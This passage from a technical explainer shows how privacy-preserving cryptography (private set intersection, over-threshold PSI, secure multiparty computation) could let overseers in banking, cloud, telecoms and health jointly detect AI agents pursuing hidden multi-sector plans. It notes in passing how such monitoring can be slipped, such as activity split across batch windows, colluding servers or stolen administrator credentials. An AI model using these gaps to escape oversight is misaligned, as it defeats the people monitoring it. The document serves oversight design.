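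To use the OPRF for PSI, the banking overseer computes the function for all its identifiers and sends the outputs to the cloud overseer. The cloud overseer obtains outputs for its own identifiers through the OPRF and looks for matches. It cannot work out the identifiers behind the unmatched outputs, because it can only compute the function with the banking overseer's help.

The fastest protocols process a whole list in one batch, without needing an exponentiation for each item. Rindal and Schoppmann's *VOLE-PSI* reports 6.2 seconds and less than 59 MB of communication for lists of 2<sup>20</sup> items, about a million, with security against malicious parties. For lists of the same size, *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) reports 0.37 seconds for a semi-honest version, or 0.16 seconds with four processor threads. That protocol sends 187 bits per item, about 25 MB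 in total. The logs in our example have about 100,000 identifiers each, so the computation for two overseers should take well under a second.

The fast protocols are also newer and more intricate, and cryptographers have had less time to find mistakes. In *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, Han, Kim and colleagues found a flaw in an existing security proof for this family of protocols, and practical attacks by a malicious party. The attacks let the party evaluate the function on more inputs than it should, so an overseer could test extra identifiers against the other's list. For lists of 100,000, a slower protocol with a simpler proof would be fast enough.

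### Counts, sums and attached data

Small changes to the protocol alter what the parties learn. If the banking overseer shuffles the cloud overseer's list before returning it, the cloud overseer can see how many identifiers match but not which ones. Another variant adds up numbers attached to the matching identifiers, such as the amount of money each agent moved, and reveals only the total.

A count could help two overseers decide whether a full comparison is worth the intrusion, but it wouldn't reveal a few hidden plans. In the six-overseer example, any two logs share about 10,000 innocent agents, and chance alone would change that number by about 100 from day to day, so ten extra agents would not be noticeable.

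PSI can also deliver data attached to a shared item. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool for this called an oblivious programmable pseudorandom function (OPPRF). The sender attaches a value to each of its items, and the receiver enters its own items. The receiver gets the attached value for each shared item and a random value for any other, and it can't tell from the value alone which kind it received. For example, the banking overseer could attach the time each agent opened an account, and the cloud overseer would obtain that time only for agents in its own log.

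### Why six overseers cannot simply compare pairs

Query A returns identifiers that appear in at least three of the six logs. The six overseers could run two-party PSI once for each of their 15 pairs and combine the results. This would find every identifier in three or more logs, but it would also reveal every identifier in exactly two logs.

In our example, about 98,400 innocent agents appear in exactly two logs, and about 15,850 appear in three or more by chance. Pairwise PSI would reveal links for the agents in exactly two logs, which Query A does not cover. For instance, the banking and health overseers would learn of about 10,000 agents that had dealt with both sectors, most of which appear in no other log.

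Multi-party PSI, which finds the items that all the parties share, would expose very little, because only about one innocent agent in the million would appear in all six logs. But the overseers would miss any plan that did not touch every sector.

The overseers could also run three-party PSI for each of the 20 possible groups of three. This would answer Query A correctly, although each overseer would learn which others held a matching identifier. Twenty runs are manageable, but 33 organisations would form 5,456 groups of three, and each organisation would take part in 496 runs.

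### Over-threshold PSI

Over-threshold PSI works among many parties and reveals only the items that at least a chosen number of them hold. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum developed a version fast enough for real network logs. They described it in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) and presented it at the NSDI networking conference in May 2026.

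Arpaci and colleagues designed their method for CANARIE, which provides internet access to more than 700 Canadian research and education institutions and runs an intrusion detection programme with 106 of them. The programme looks for outside addresses that contact several institutions within a short time, a rule with a reported recall of 95%. The institutions currently send CANARIE their logs in plain text so that it can apply this rule, which means CANARIE sees far more than the rule requires. The method is meant to let CANARIE apply the same rule without seeing the addresses.

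Their protocol uses Shamir's secret sharing. Secret sharing splits a value into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Shamir's method hides the secret in a curve. For a threshold of three, someone picks two random coefficients, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, and forms

*P*(*x*) = *S* + *c*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*²

where *S* is the secret. Each party gets one point on the curve. Three points determine the whole curve, and its value at *x* = 0 is the secret. With only two points, every possible secret still fits.

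Arpaci and colleagues set the secret to 0 for every item and make this public. The shares hide which item they belong to. Every participant that holds an item computes the same curve for it, because the coefficients are keyed hashes of the item. Each participant's share is the point on the curve at its own participant number. If three participants' shares combine to give 0, the shares almost certainly belong to the same item.

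For example, take arithmetic modulo 31, a threshold of three, and an identifier whose coefficients are 5 and 7. The curve is *P*(*x*) = 5*x* + 7*x*². Parties 1, 2 and 4 hold the identifier and compute:

- *P*(1) = 12
- *P*(2) = 38, which leaves 7
- *P*(4) = 132, which leaves 8

To find the value at 0, the aggregator, the party that combines the protected contributions, multiplies each share by a weight that depends only on the party numbers. This is Lagrange interpolation, and the weights for parties 1, 2 and 4 are 8/3, −2 and 1/3. Modulo 31, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 21, because 3 × 21 = 63 leaves 1. The weights therefore become 13, 29 and 21, and the sum is

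12 × 13 + 7 × 29 + 8 × 21 = 527 = 17 × 31,

which leaves 0. If party 4 had held a different identifier and sent 9, the sum would have been 548, which leaves 21, and the aggregator would have seen no match.

The aggregator learns nothing from two shares of the same identifier, because any two values lie on some curve of this kind that passes through 0. Three unrelated shares can give 0 by accident. Modulo 31, this would happen about once in 31 attempts. Arpaci and colleagues use the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, and for an average hour of the CANARIE data, the chance of even one accidental match then works out at about one in 50 million.

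### Bins of size one

The aggregator still has to know which shares to combine. If each overseer sent 100,000 unlabelled shares, the aggregator would have to try every possible trio of shares, or about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> combinations. Labelling each share with a keyed hash of its item would make the search trivial, but the aggregator could then count the items any two overseers had in common, including those below the threshold.

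An earlier protocol by Mahdavi and colleagues sorted the shares into bins, so that the aggregator only had to combine shares from the same bin. Several items could fall into one bin, so the participants had to pad every bin to the same size with dummy shares to hide how many real ones it held. The aggregator then had to try every combination within each bin, which Arpaci and colleagues estimate would take several days for an hour of CANARIE's data.

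Arpaci and colleagues allow only one share per bin. In the simpler of their two versions, the protocol works as follows:

1. The participants agree on a secret key and keep it from the aggregator. They also tell one another how many items they have, and the largest number is *M*.
2. Each participant prepares 20 tables, each with *t* × *M* bins, where *t* is the threshold. A keyed hash assigns each item to a bin in each table. If two items fall into the same bin, a second keyed hash ranks them, and the participant keeps only the lower one.
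3. The participant puts its share of each remaining item into the item's bin, fills the empty bins with random numbers and sends the tables to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator takes every possible group of *t* participants and combines their shares bin by bin, always from the same position in the same table.
5. Wherever the result is 0, the aggregator sends the position to the participants in that group. Each looks up which of its own items it put there.

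Step 4 takes much less computation than before because the aggregator tries combinations of participants rather than items. With six overseers and a threshold of three, there are only 20 groups. Each table has 300,000 bins, so each overseer sends six million shares, or about 48 MB at eight bytes per share.

The drawback is that collisions push items out of the tables. A shared item is lost from a table if any of the three participants drops it there. Participants use the same ranking, so they tend to keep the same items, but one participant may have an item the others lack that displaces the shared item from its bin. Using 20 tables makes it very unlikely that a shared item is lost from all of them.

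The number 20 comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be an item's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Another item displaces it only by landing in the same bin, which has probability 1/(*tM*), and by ranking lower, which has probability *p*. With up to *M* items, a participant keeps the item with probability of at least about *e*<sup>−*p*/*t*</sup>. The probability that all *t* participants keep it is at least *e*<sup>−*p*</sup>. Averaged over all values of *p*, the chance of losing the item from one table is at most

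∫₀¹ (1 − *e*<sup>−*p*</sup>) d*p* = *e*<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 0.37.

With 28 independent tables, the chance of losing an item from all of them falls below 2<sup>−40</sup>, a common target in cryptography. Two refinements reduce the number of tables needed to 20. Every second table reverses the ranking of the one before, so an item that tends to lose its place in one table tends to keep it in the next. Participants also go through their items a second time with a different hash and put more shares into bins that are still empty. Together, these reduce the chance of losing an item from a pair of tables to about 0.061. The chance of losing it from all ten pairs is then 2<sup>−40.3</sup>, or about one in 1.3 trillion.

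Nobody could run enough trials to observe a failure that rare, so Arpaci and colleagues ran ten million trials with fewer tables. The losses stayed well below the calculated limits. In practice, overseers would miss far more matches because of differently formatted phone numbers than because of full bins.

Each overseer learns which of its own identifiers reached the threshold, but not which other overseers hold them. An overseer that does not hold an identifier never learns of it. The aggregator learns, for example, that the cloud, telecoms and banking logs have an identifier in common, but not what the identifier is.

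### The CANARIE test

Arpaci and colleagues tested the protocol on connection logs from 54 CANARIE institutions over one week in November 2023. The programme collected about 8 billion log entries a day, or roughly 700 GB after compression. Most of this data never reached the protocol, because each institution first reduced its entries for each hour to a list of the distinct outside addresses that had opened a connection to it. An average of 33 institutions had addresses to contribute each hour, and the longest list in each hour averaged 144,045 addresses.

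With a threshold of three, the aggregator took 170 seconds on average to process an hour of data. The slowest hour took 438 seconds and involved 40 institutions, the longest of whose lists had 220,011 addresses. The server had 80 processor cores running at 2.4 GHz, and none of the experiments needed more than 14 GB of memory.

These times cover only the aggregator's part, not the time participants needed to prepare their shares and send them over the network. In separate tests with a threshold of three, Arpaci and colleagues found that preparing the shares had become the slower stage, but participants can do this in parallel, each on its own machines.

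Hourly batches also delay detection, on top of the time the cryptography takes. An address that contacts a third institution five minutes into an hour goes unnoticed until the hour ends and the aggregator has finished, almost an hour later. If it contacts two institutions at 10:50 and a third at 11:10, neither batch contains all three contacts, and the protocol misses it. Overlapping batches, such as a two-hour batch every hour, would catch it, but the lists would be longer.

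The test shows that over-threshold PSI can keep up with a real network on one large server. Nobody has reported running it on agent logs, so it is unclear how well it would work for AI agents. The speed should be similar, since the protocol treats every identifier as a string of bits, whether it belongs to a machine or an agent. But the matches may be less useful. An outside address that opens connections inside three universities is unusual, while an honest agent may well use a cloud service, a phone company and a bank on the same day.

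### Who holds the key

In the version above, which Arpaci and colleagues call non-interactive, every participant has the same key. This is safe only if the aggregator never gets it. If one overseer passed the key on, or an intruder stole it and also gained access to the aggregator, the aggregator's tables would protect identifiers little better than hashed lists would. Anyone with the key and the tables could compute the shares for each of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and check whether they appeared in a table.

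The collusion-safe version replaces the shared key with separate pieces held by several key holders, which can be participants themselves. A participant obtains its shares from them through an OPRF and a related protocol, without revealing its items to them or learning the key. This version stays secure as long as at least one key holder doesn't collude with the aggregator.

| | Non-interactive | Collusion-safe |
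|---|---|---|
| Who has the key | Every participant | Several key holders, one piece each |
| Security fails if | The aggregator colludes with any participant | The aggregator colludes with every key holder |
| Communication | One message from each participant, then the result | Five rounds |
| Time to prepare shares | Shorter | About ten times as long |
| Suitable aggregator | A neutral outside body | Can be one of the participants |

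The collusion-safe version takes more work because each participant needs the key holders' help 40 times for every item, twice for each of the 20 tables. An overseer with 100,000 identifiers would make 4 million requests, although it could send them in batches.

CANARIE is a natural choice of aggregator for the non-interactive version, because the institutions already trust it with their full logs. Six overseers from different sectors may not have such a body, and each might object to another taking that role. The collusion-safe version seems better for them, because an agent that broke into one overseer's machines would not find the whole key there. But Arpaci and colleagues prove both versions secure only against semi-honest parties.

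### How the cost grows

The aggregator's work grows in proportion to *t*²*M* · C(*N*, *t*), where *N* is the number of participants and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of them. When calibrated to the average CANARIE run, the formula predicts about 470 seconds for the slowest hour, which had 40 institutions and 220,011 addresses. The measured time was 438 seconds, so the formula seems reasonably accurate at this scale.

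Except for the first, which was measured, the times in the following table are calculated from the formula. They assume the same server and leave out share preparation and network delays.

| Participants | Longest list | Threshold | Aggregator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 institutions (measured average) | 144,045 | 3 | 170 seconds |
| 6 overseers | 100,000 | 3 | 0.4 seconds |
| 100 institutions | 144,045 | 3 | 84 minutes |
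| 33 institutions | 144,045 | 4 | 38 minutes |
| 33 institutions | 144,045 | 5 | 5.7 hours |
| 1,000 firms | 10,000 | 3 | 4.2 days |

With six overseers, the aggregator takes negligible time, even with ten times as many agents. With 100 institutions, it takes more than the hour between batches, so it would fall further behind with every batch. At CANARIE's average list size, the aggregator can keep up with hourly batches from about 89 institutions, fewer than the 106 in CANARIE's programme. It could handle more by splitting the work among several servers, because it can check each group of participants separately.

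The last row is relevant to AI agents because few sector overseers hold agent logs today. If a thousand banks, cloud providers and phone companies each took part directly, the number of groups would be enormous, even with short lists. Merging each sector's lists first, so that the sector takes part as one participant, would take much less computation. But someone would then have to see the merged list, or the sector would have to compute it privately.

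A higher threshold also takes much more computation when there are many participants. With 33 institutions, raising it from three to five makes the aggregator's work about 120 times greater. The threshold hardly matters with six overseers, because they can form at most 20 groups of any given size.

### Showing who else holds a match

An overseer that learns only that one of its identifiers reached the threshold doesn't know which other overseers to contact. Yang and colleagues argue that investigators often need to know who the other holders are, for example to establish where evidence came from or to coordinate an inquiry into money laundering. In traceable over-threshold PSI, one participant acts as leader. It learns which of its own items reached the threshold, how many participants hold each one and who they are, while the other participants learn nothing.

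The leader splits each of its items into shares, one for each participant. It attaches the shares to the item and sends each participant its share by OPPRF, so a participant receives the real share only if it has the item, and otherwise receives a random value. Later, the leader collects the shares in the same way and tries to reconstruct the item. If it succeeds, the participants whose shares lie on the curve are the ones that hold the item.

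If the shares came back unchanged, the leader could compare them with the ones it had sent and learn who held each of its items, even when the number of holders was below the threshold. To prevent this, each of the other participants creates a new curve with the secret 0 and distributes points on it, and everyone adds the points they receive to their shares. Adding 0 leaves the original secret unchanged, so the leader can still reconstruct an item if enough participants hold it, but it can no longer recognise individual shares.

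Yang and colleagues built two versions. The faster one remains secure if up to *t* − 2 participants collude, where *t* is the threshold. With a threshold of three, it tolerates only one colluding participant, so the leader and one partner could together discover whether another overseer held a particular item. The slower version remains secure even if all but one of the participants collude. Both are secure only against semi-honest parties.

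Their tests included a case with six participants and a threshold of three, as in our example. With 65,536 items each, the faster version took 7.7 seconds and the slower one 299 seconds, on a machine with 80 virtual processor cores and a local network without delays. At the same rate, 100,000 identifiers each would take about 12 seconds with the faster version and 7.6 minutes with the slower one.

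One run can't answer Query A, because the leader learns only about items in its own log. If the cloud overseer leads, an agent that appears only in the telecoms, banking and health logs goes unnoticed. Four of the six overseers would have to take turns as leader, since any three holders must include at least one of the four. Four runs would take about 47 seconds with the faster version and half an hour with the slower one.

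Arpaci and colleagues' protocol could provide the same information with little extra work, because the aggregator already knows which participants hold each match and could send this along with the bin positions. Telling the banking overseer that a flagged agent also appears in the health log would help an investigation, but it would reveal something about a person's health dealings before anyone had established that the agent had done anything wrong.

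### Questions about order, amounts and context

PSI only checks whether identifiers are equal, but overseers can use it to answer somewhat more complex queries by filtering their logs first. For Query B, the cloud overseer could enter only the identifiers of agents that rented servers, the telecoms overseer only those of agents that obtained phone numbers, and the banking overseer only those of agents that opened payment accounts. Three-party PSI would then find the agents that did all three, but it would not show whether they did so in the right order or within six hours.

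The overseers could approximate the time limit by adding a time window to each identifier. Suppose a six-hour window starts every hour, and each overseer enters an agent once for every window in which it acted. Three actions within five hours of each other would always share at least one window, and actions more than six hours apart never would. Each action belongs to six windows, so the lists would be up to six times as long. The match would still be the same whether the agent rented the servers first or last.

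Attaching the exact times to the identifiers would let an overseer check the order itself. But the overseer would then see the times for every matching agent, including all the honest call centres.

Amounts are difficult for the same reason. Suppose an agent moves €4,000 through each of three banks to stay below a €10,000 reporting limit. Over-threshold PSI among the banks would return the agent's identifier, but it would do the same if the payments had been €4 each. The variant that adds up attached numbers gives one total for all matching agents, not a total for each.

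The result also gives no context for an identifier, such as how many times an agent appears in the cloud log or what the servers were for. Private set intersection cannot answer Query C, which looks for related entries without a shared identifier.

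## Secure multiparty computation: asking richer questions of separate logs

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the result. Unlike private set intersection, it can handle amounts and the order of events. Three banks could add up the money each agent moved through all of them and reveal only the identifiers whose total exceeded €10,000. The agent that sent €4,000 through each bank would appear in the result, but the one that sent €4 through each would not.

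Andrew Yao introduced MPC in 1982, and by the end of that decade cryptographers had shown that it works for any function a computer can evaluate. International standards for it now exist. However, *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) points out that the structure of a computation strongly affects the protocol's efficiency.

### Arithmetic on split numbers

Most MPC systems break a function into additions and multiplications and carry these out on secret shares. Additive shares, which are random numbers that add up to the secret, are simpler than the points on a curve that the over-threshold protocol used.

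Suppose two servers do arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of every result. Real systems typically use 64-bit numbers. To share the number 8, a bank picks a random number, 53, and sends it to server 1. It sends 55 to server 2, because 53 + 55 = 108, which leaves 8. Neither server learns anything about the secret, since the number it receives is compatible with any secret. Another bank shares the number 7 as 21 and 86.

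The servers can add the two secrets without exchanging any messages. Server 1 computes 53 + 21 = 74, and server 2 computes 55 + 86 = 141, which is 41 modulo 100. The results, 74 and 41, are shares of the sum, because 74 + 41 = 115, which is 15 modulo 100.

Multiplication is harder because (53 + 55) × (21 + 86) includes products such as 53 × 86, which mix one server's share with the other's. Donald Beaver's 1991 solution uses a triple that the servers prepare in advance, made up of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*. Each server has a share of each number but doesn't know any of the three values.

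| | Value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 8 | 53 | 55 |
| *y* | 7 | 21 | 86 |
| *a* | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| *b* | 62 | 90 | 72 |
| *c* = *ab* | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The multiplication then takes three steps:

1. Each server adds its shares of *x* and *a* and sends the other the result. The results are 64 and 74, so both servers learn that *x* + *a* = 38.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. The results are 11 and 58, so *y* + *b* = 69.
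3. Each server multiplies its share of *y* by 38, subtracts 69 times its share of *a*, and adds its share of *c*. Server 1 gets 798 − 759 + 45 = 84. Server 2 gets 3,268 − 1,311 + 15 = 1,972, which leaves 72.

The sum of 84 and 72 is 156, which is 56 modulo 100, or 8 × 7. This works because (*x* + *a*)*y* − *a*(*y* + *b*) + *ab* = *xy*. Both servers see 38 and 69, but they learn nothing about *x* and *y* from these values as long as *a* and *b* are random and unknown. The servers can use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same *a*, subtracting one masked value from the other would reveal the difference between the secrets.

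The triples don't depend on the data, so the servers can prepare them before anyone asks a question. *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025), which describes an MPC system for database queries, reports that its fastest method produces about 5 million 32-bit triples a second. Published run times for two-server protocols often leave out this preparation.

### Comparing two times

To check the order of two events, the servers have to compare the events' times, which is easiest if they hold shares of each bit. For single bits, addition modulo 2 is the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ. Each server can compute its share of the result alone. Multiplication is AND, which gives 1 if both bits are 1, and the servers have to exchange messages to compute it. XOR and AND are enough to build a circuit for any function.

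Suppose an agent obtained a phone number in hour 7 and rented a server in hour 5, or 0111 and 0101 in binary. Baum and Buxbaum use a circuit with five steps to check whether the phone number came later. The servers only ever see shares, but the actual bits make the steps easier to follow:

1. XOR the two times, which gives 0010. The 1 marks the place where they differ.
2. Turn every bit to the right of the leftmost 1 into a 1, which gives 0011.
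3. XOR this with a copy of itself shifted one place to the right, 0001. The result is 0010, which marks only the first difference.
4. AND this with the phone time, 0111, which gives 0010. This picks out the phone time's bit at the first difference.
5. XOR all the bits of the result, which gives 1, so the phone number came later.

If the agent had obtained the phone number in hour 5 and rented the server in hour 7, step 4 would have given 0000 and step 5 would have given 0.

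### Why distance determines the latency

Steps 2 and 4 of the comparison require three rounds of communication for 4-bit numbers, and the same design takes seven rounds for 64-bit numbers. In each round, the servers have to wait for one another's messages before continuing.

Suppose a message takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two distant servers. If the servers compared 100,000 pairs of 64-bit times one after another, they would spend almost two hours waiting. If they sent the messages for all the pairs together, they would wait only 70 milliseconds, plus the time needed to transmit the data. MPC systems therefore process whole columns of a table at once.

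*CryptDough* (Faisal, Lanz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much distance still slows computation with this kind of batching. Three servers on a local network managed 168 million multiplications or 30 million comparisons a second. With limited bandwidth and a round-trip time raised to 20 milliseconds, the rates fell to 19 million and 7 million. Additions, which need no messages between servers, slowed much less, from 306 million to 253 million a second.

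Garbled circuits avoid most of the waiting. One party, the garbler, writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels. The other party, the evaluator, receives one label for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one of the four ciphertexts at each gate. It works through the circuit without knowing which bits the labels stand for. It gets the labels for its own inputs by oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides from the garbler which labels the evaluator chose. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the circuit's depth, but the parties must send several ciphertexts for every bit. Baum and Buxbaum consider this impractical for most large tables, though garbled circuits may suit two distant overseers with a small question.

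### Who runs the servers

The six overseers could each run a server, but more servers mean more messages. Baum and Buxbaum designed ORQ for the outsourced setting, in which any number of data owners send shares of their data to a few servers run by different organisations. The servers compute on the shares and send shares of the result to whoever is entitled to see it. The run time depends on the total number of rows, not the number of data owners. ORQ would therefore take no longer for a thousand firms than for six overseers with the same total number of rows, whereas over-threshold PSI would take days for a thousand firms.

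ORQ keeps the overseers' logs private only if the servers don't collude. It has protocols for two, three and four servers, and each assumes that an attacker controls no more than one. With three servers, each secret has three shares and each server holds two of them, so any two servers together hold all three. Two colluding servers could therefore reconstruct every row that the overseers had submitted, including times and amounts. They could follow the protocol and combine their shares afterwards, so the overseers would see no sign of it. Two colluding servers could do the same in the two-server and four-server protocols.

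Choosing who runs the servers is therefore at least as important as choosing the protocol. The operators should have separate staff and hosting companies, because an AI agent that stole administrator credentials for two servers could read as much as two colluding operators could.

CryptDough, a later system from the same group at Boston University, also supports the SPDZ2k protocol, which stays secure even if a majority of the servers are malicious. With SPDZ2k, an overseer that ran one of two servers would not have to trust the other. But the protocol reduces the rate on a local network from 30 million comparisons a second to 130,000, not counting the preparation.

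ORQ's four-server protocol is meant to withstand one malicious server. If the honest servers detect cheating, they stop, so a malicious server could block a query but shouldn't be able to read the logs or falsify the result. In 2026, Andreas Brüggemann and Thomas Schneider published an attack on the protocol. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so other software using it was also vulnerable. Baum and Buxbaum report that the repaired version takes about twice as long for some queries but is up to three times faster for others, because it checks for cheating in larger batches.

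### Programs that cannot branch

Unlike an ordinary program, an MPC program can't save time by skipping work that the data make unnecessary, because a server that saw it skip a row would learn something about that row. For example, to replace *c* with *a* only if *a* is greater than *b*, the servers first compute a hidden bit *k*, which is 1 if *a* is greater and 0 otherwise, and then set *c* to *ka* + (1 − *k*)*c*. They write to *c* in either case, so they can't tell whether its value changed.

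An oblivious program behaves the same for all inputs of the same size. An oblivious filter on 100,000 rows returns 100,000 rows, each with a hidden bit marking whether it passed. The overseers' query would therefore take as long on a day without any hidden plans as on a day with ten.

This becomes very slow when the servers join two tables by matching rows that share a key, such as an agent's identifier. If an agent rented 50 servers and obtained 50 phone numbers, joining the two logs produces 2,500 rows for that agent alone. An ordinary database produces only the matching rows, but MPC also keeps the number of matches secret, so the simplest safe method allows for the worst case, in which every row has the same identifier. For two logs of a million rows each, that means a trillion pairs, or about nine hours at 30 million comparisons a second. A third log of the same size would raise the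 time to more than 1,000 years.

Earlier systems either accepted this overhead, capped the output and silently dropped any matches beyond the cap, or revealed the number of matches to the servers. ORQ avoids the problem in many cases by sorting. Suppose each agent appears at most once in the cloud log but can appear several times in the telecoms log. The servers put both logs in one table, sort it by identifier with the cloud entry first, and copy each rental time down to the telecoms entries with the same identifier.

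| Identifier | Log | Time | Rental time copied down | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cloud | 09:00 | | No |
| B | Cloud | 10:00 | | No |
| B | Telecoms | 11:00 | 10:00 | Yes |
| B | Telecoms | 13:00 | 10:00 | Yes |
| C | Telecoms | 12:00 | | No |

The result can't have more rows than the telecoms log, whatever the data. To copy the times, the servers compare rows one place apart, then two, four, eight and so on. About 20 steps are enough for a million rows.

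Sorting also has to hide the data. Quicksort, a common sorting method, moves rows according to the results of comparisons, which would reveal the rows' order. ORQ's servers therefore shuffle the table beforehand in a way that none of them knows. They can then use the comparison results openly, because these show only how the randomly shuffled rows relate to one another. They also attach a different number to each key so that equal keys don't stand out. The work grows roughly as *n* log *n* for *n* rows, instead of *n*<sup>2</sup>.

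If both logs contain duplicates, ORQ can often first reduce one of them to a single row per agent, for example with the agent's total payments. This doesn't work if the query compares individual times in one log with individual times in the other. Baum and Buxbaum list such queries among those for which ORQ falls back on comparing every pair of rows. Query B is one of them whenever an agent can rent more than one server.

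### From Conclave to CryptDough

Conclave, a system from 2019, let data owners do as much of a query as possible on their own machines and used MPC only for the rest. It was designed for three semi-honest owners and could hand computationally demanding steps to a party that the others trusted. Senate, published in 2021, supported any number of parties and stayed secure even if most of them were malicious, but its published tests used at most 80,000 rows. It also assumed that each party contributed a whole table. That assumption would fit six overseers with one log each, but not a banking log divided among a hundred banks.

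ORQ, presented at the SOSP systems conference in 2025, can filter, join, group, sort, count, add and average, and find minimum and maximum values. Baum and Buxbaum tested it on 31 queries, including all 22 in TPC-H, a standard benchmark based on business records such as customers and orders. The TPC-H queries averaged 5.8 million input rows, and most took no more than a few minutes on a local network. On a network with a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds, they took 1.2 to 6.9 times as long.

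CryptDough, accepted for the same conference in 2026, adds time windows and neural networks. A session window groups actions that follow one another closely, so overseers could count how many sectors an agent dealt with in one burst of activity, without specifying the order of its actions. On nine queries from the ORQ tests, with about 5 million rows per table, CryptDough was on average 1.5 times as fast as ORQ.

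Faisal and colleagues also tested CryptDough on an invented medical study. The servers classified 64 chest X-rays, joined the results with 1,000 patient records, searched 16,000 measurements for periods of low blood oxygen, and counted diagnoses in each treatment group.

| Task | Protection | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORQ, sorting 537 million rows | Three servers, semi-honest | Local | Just over 70 minutes |
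| ORQ, sorting 537 million rows | Four servers, one malicious | Local | Under 2 hours |
| ORQ, slowest TPC-H query, about 7.5 million rows | Four servers, one malicious | Local | 42 minutes |
| ORQ, slowest TPC-H query, 75 million rows | Four servers, one malicious | Wide-area | 18 hours |
| CryptDough, medical study | Semi-honest | Local | About 1 minute |
| CryptDough, medical study | Semi-honest | Wide-area | Under 5 minutes |
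| CryptDough, medical study | Malicious minority | Wide-area | 18 minutes |
| CryptDough, medical study | Malicious majority | Wide-area | Just over 1 hour |

The wide-area network in these tests had a bandwidth of 6 gigabits per second, more than many public bodies could count on between their offices.

Faisal and colleagues benchmark CryptDough against other MPC systems, not against ordinary processing. As a rough guide, a modern processor core can compare about a billion pairs of numbers a second, so 32 cores could compare about 32 billion. CryptDough's three servers compared 30 million a second with 32 threads each, which makes MPC around a thousand times slower for this operation. The difference is smaller for whole queries, because an ordinary database also spends time moving data.

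None of these tests used agent logs, but the speed should carry over to them, as it should for private set intersection. There is less evidence about daily operation. Faisal and colleagues write that MPC has few real deployments, mostly for simple statistics and basic machine learning. CryptDough also has to restart a computation if a server fails.

### Query B, step by step

Query B looks for a server rental, a phone number and a new payment account, in that order and within six hours. If each agent appeared only once in each log, the servers could join the three logs on the identifier and compare the times. To allow for several rentals, phone numbers and accounts per agent, they could use sorting and copying directly:

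1. The cloud, telecoms and banking overseers each select the relevant entries from their own logs. They split the identifiers, times and event types into shares and send these to the servers.
2. The servers put all the rows in one table and sort it by identifier, then by time. This takes the place of a join, because all of an agent's actions are now next to each other.
3. They copy the time of the agent's latest server rental down the table.
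4. At each phone number, they save the rental time they have just copied, and then copy the saved time further down.
5. At each new account, they check whether the saved time is at most six hours earlier.
6. They filter out all other rows, remove duplicates and reveal the remaining identifiers.

The table below shows the steps for one agent.

| Time | Action | Latest rental | Latest rental before a phone number | Match? |
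|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Rents a server | 08:00 | | |
| 09:00 | Obtains a phone number | 08:00 | 08:00 | |
| 13:00 | Rents another server | 13:00 | 08:00 | |
| 13:30 | Opens an account | 13:00 | 08:00 | Yes, 5.5 hours |
| 15:00 | Opens another account | 13:00 | 08:00 | No, 7 hours |

The rental at 13:00 doesn't count for either account, because the agent obtained no phone number after it. Saving only the latest suitable rental is enough, because if that one is more than six hours before the account, all earlier ones are too.

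Nobody has published a run time for this query, but the benchmarks allow an estimate. Suppose each of the three logs contains a million relevant entries, ten for each of its 100,000 agents. The combined table has three million rows, which the servers pad to 2<sup>22</sup>, or about 4.2 million. The estimate for three semi-honest servers on a local network has two main parts:

- **Sorting.** ORQ sorted 537 million rows in about 70 minutes. If the time grows with *n* log *n*, 4.2 million rows take about 25 seconds. Sorting by both identifier and time takes two sorts, or 50 seconds.
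- **Copying.** Each of the two copying passes takes 22 steps. With two comparisons per row at each step, this comes to about 370 million comparisons, or 12 seconds at CryptDough's speed. The multiplications add about two seconds.

Query B would therefore take a little over a minute, roughly 60 times as long as the second or so that an ordinary database might need for the same rows. The estimate for the wide-area network assumes that sorting slows down as much as comparisons do. The ranges for four servers allow for sorting to take up to six times as long with the repaired protocol, a slowdown that Baum and Buxbaum observed only for smaller tables.

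| | Local network | Wide-area network |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers, semi-honest | About 1 minute | About 5 minutes |
| Four servers, one malicious | 2 to 9 minutes | 7 to 28 minutes |

These figures combine measurements from two systems and different machines, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even then, the overseers could run the query several times a day, and with three semi-honest servers they could run it every hour.

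### Detection models on shared data

Someone has to know the pattern before writing Query B. A neural network can instead learn patterns from examples, and MPC can train it on data from several organisations without revealing their records. The servers hold the training data and the network's weights as shares. Most of the computation is multiplication and addition. Between layers, the network often replaces negative numbers with 0, which takes a comparison followed by a multiplication.

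In *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection* (2025), Unruh, Ramirez Agudelo and Karl of the German Aerospace Center trained a three-layer network this way on ToN_IoT, a public dataset for studying attacks on networks of connected devices. It reached about 94% accuracy on test data. As expected, this was close to the accuracy of a network trained without MPC, because the servers do essentially the same arithmetic, apart from rounding.

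The prototype shows that such training is possible, but not how practical it is. The only published account, a short conference abstract without peer review, identifies heavy computation and communication as the main obstacle but gives no run times. Overseers would also need labelled examples of cross-sector plans, and hardly any exist. A network trained on intrusions into connected devices is unlikely to detect an agent that rents servers and opens accounts with valid credentials.

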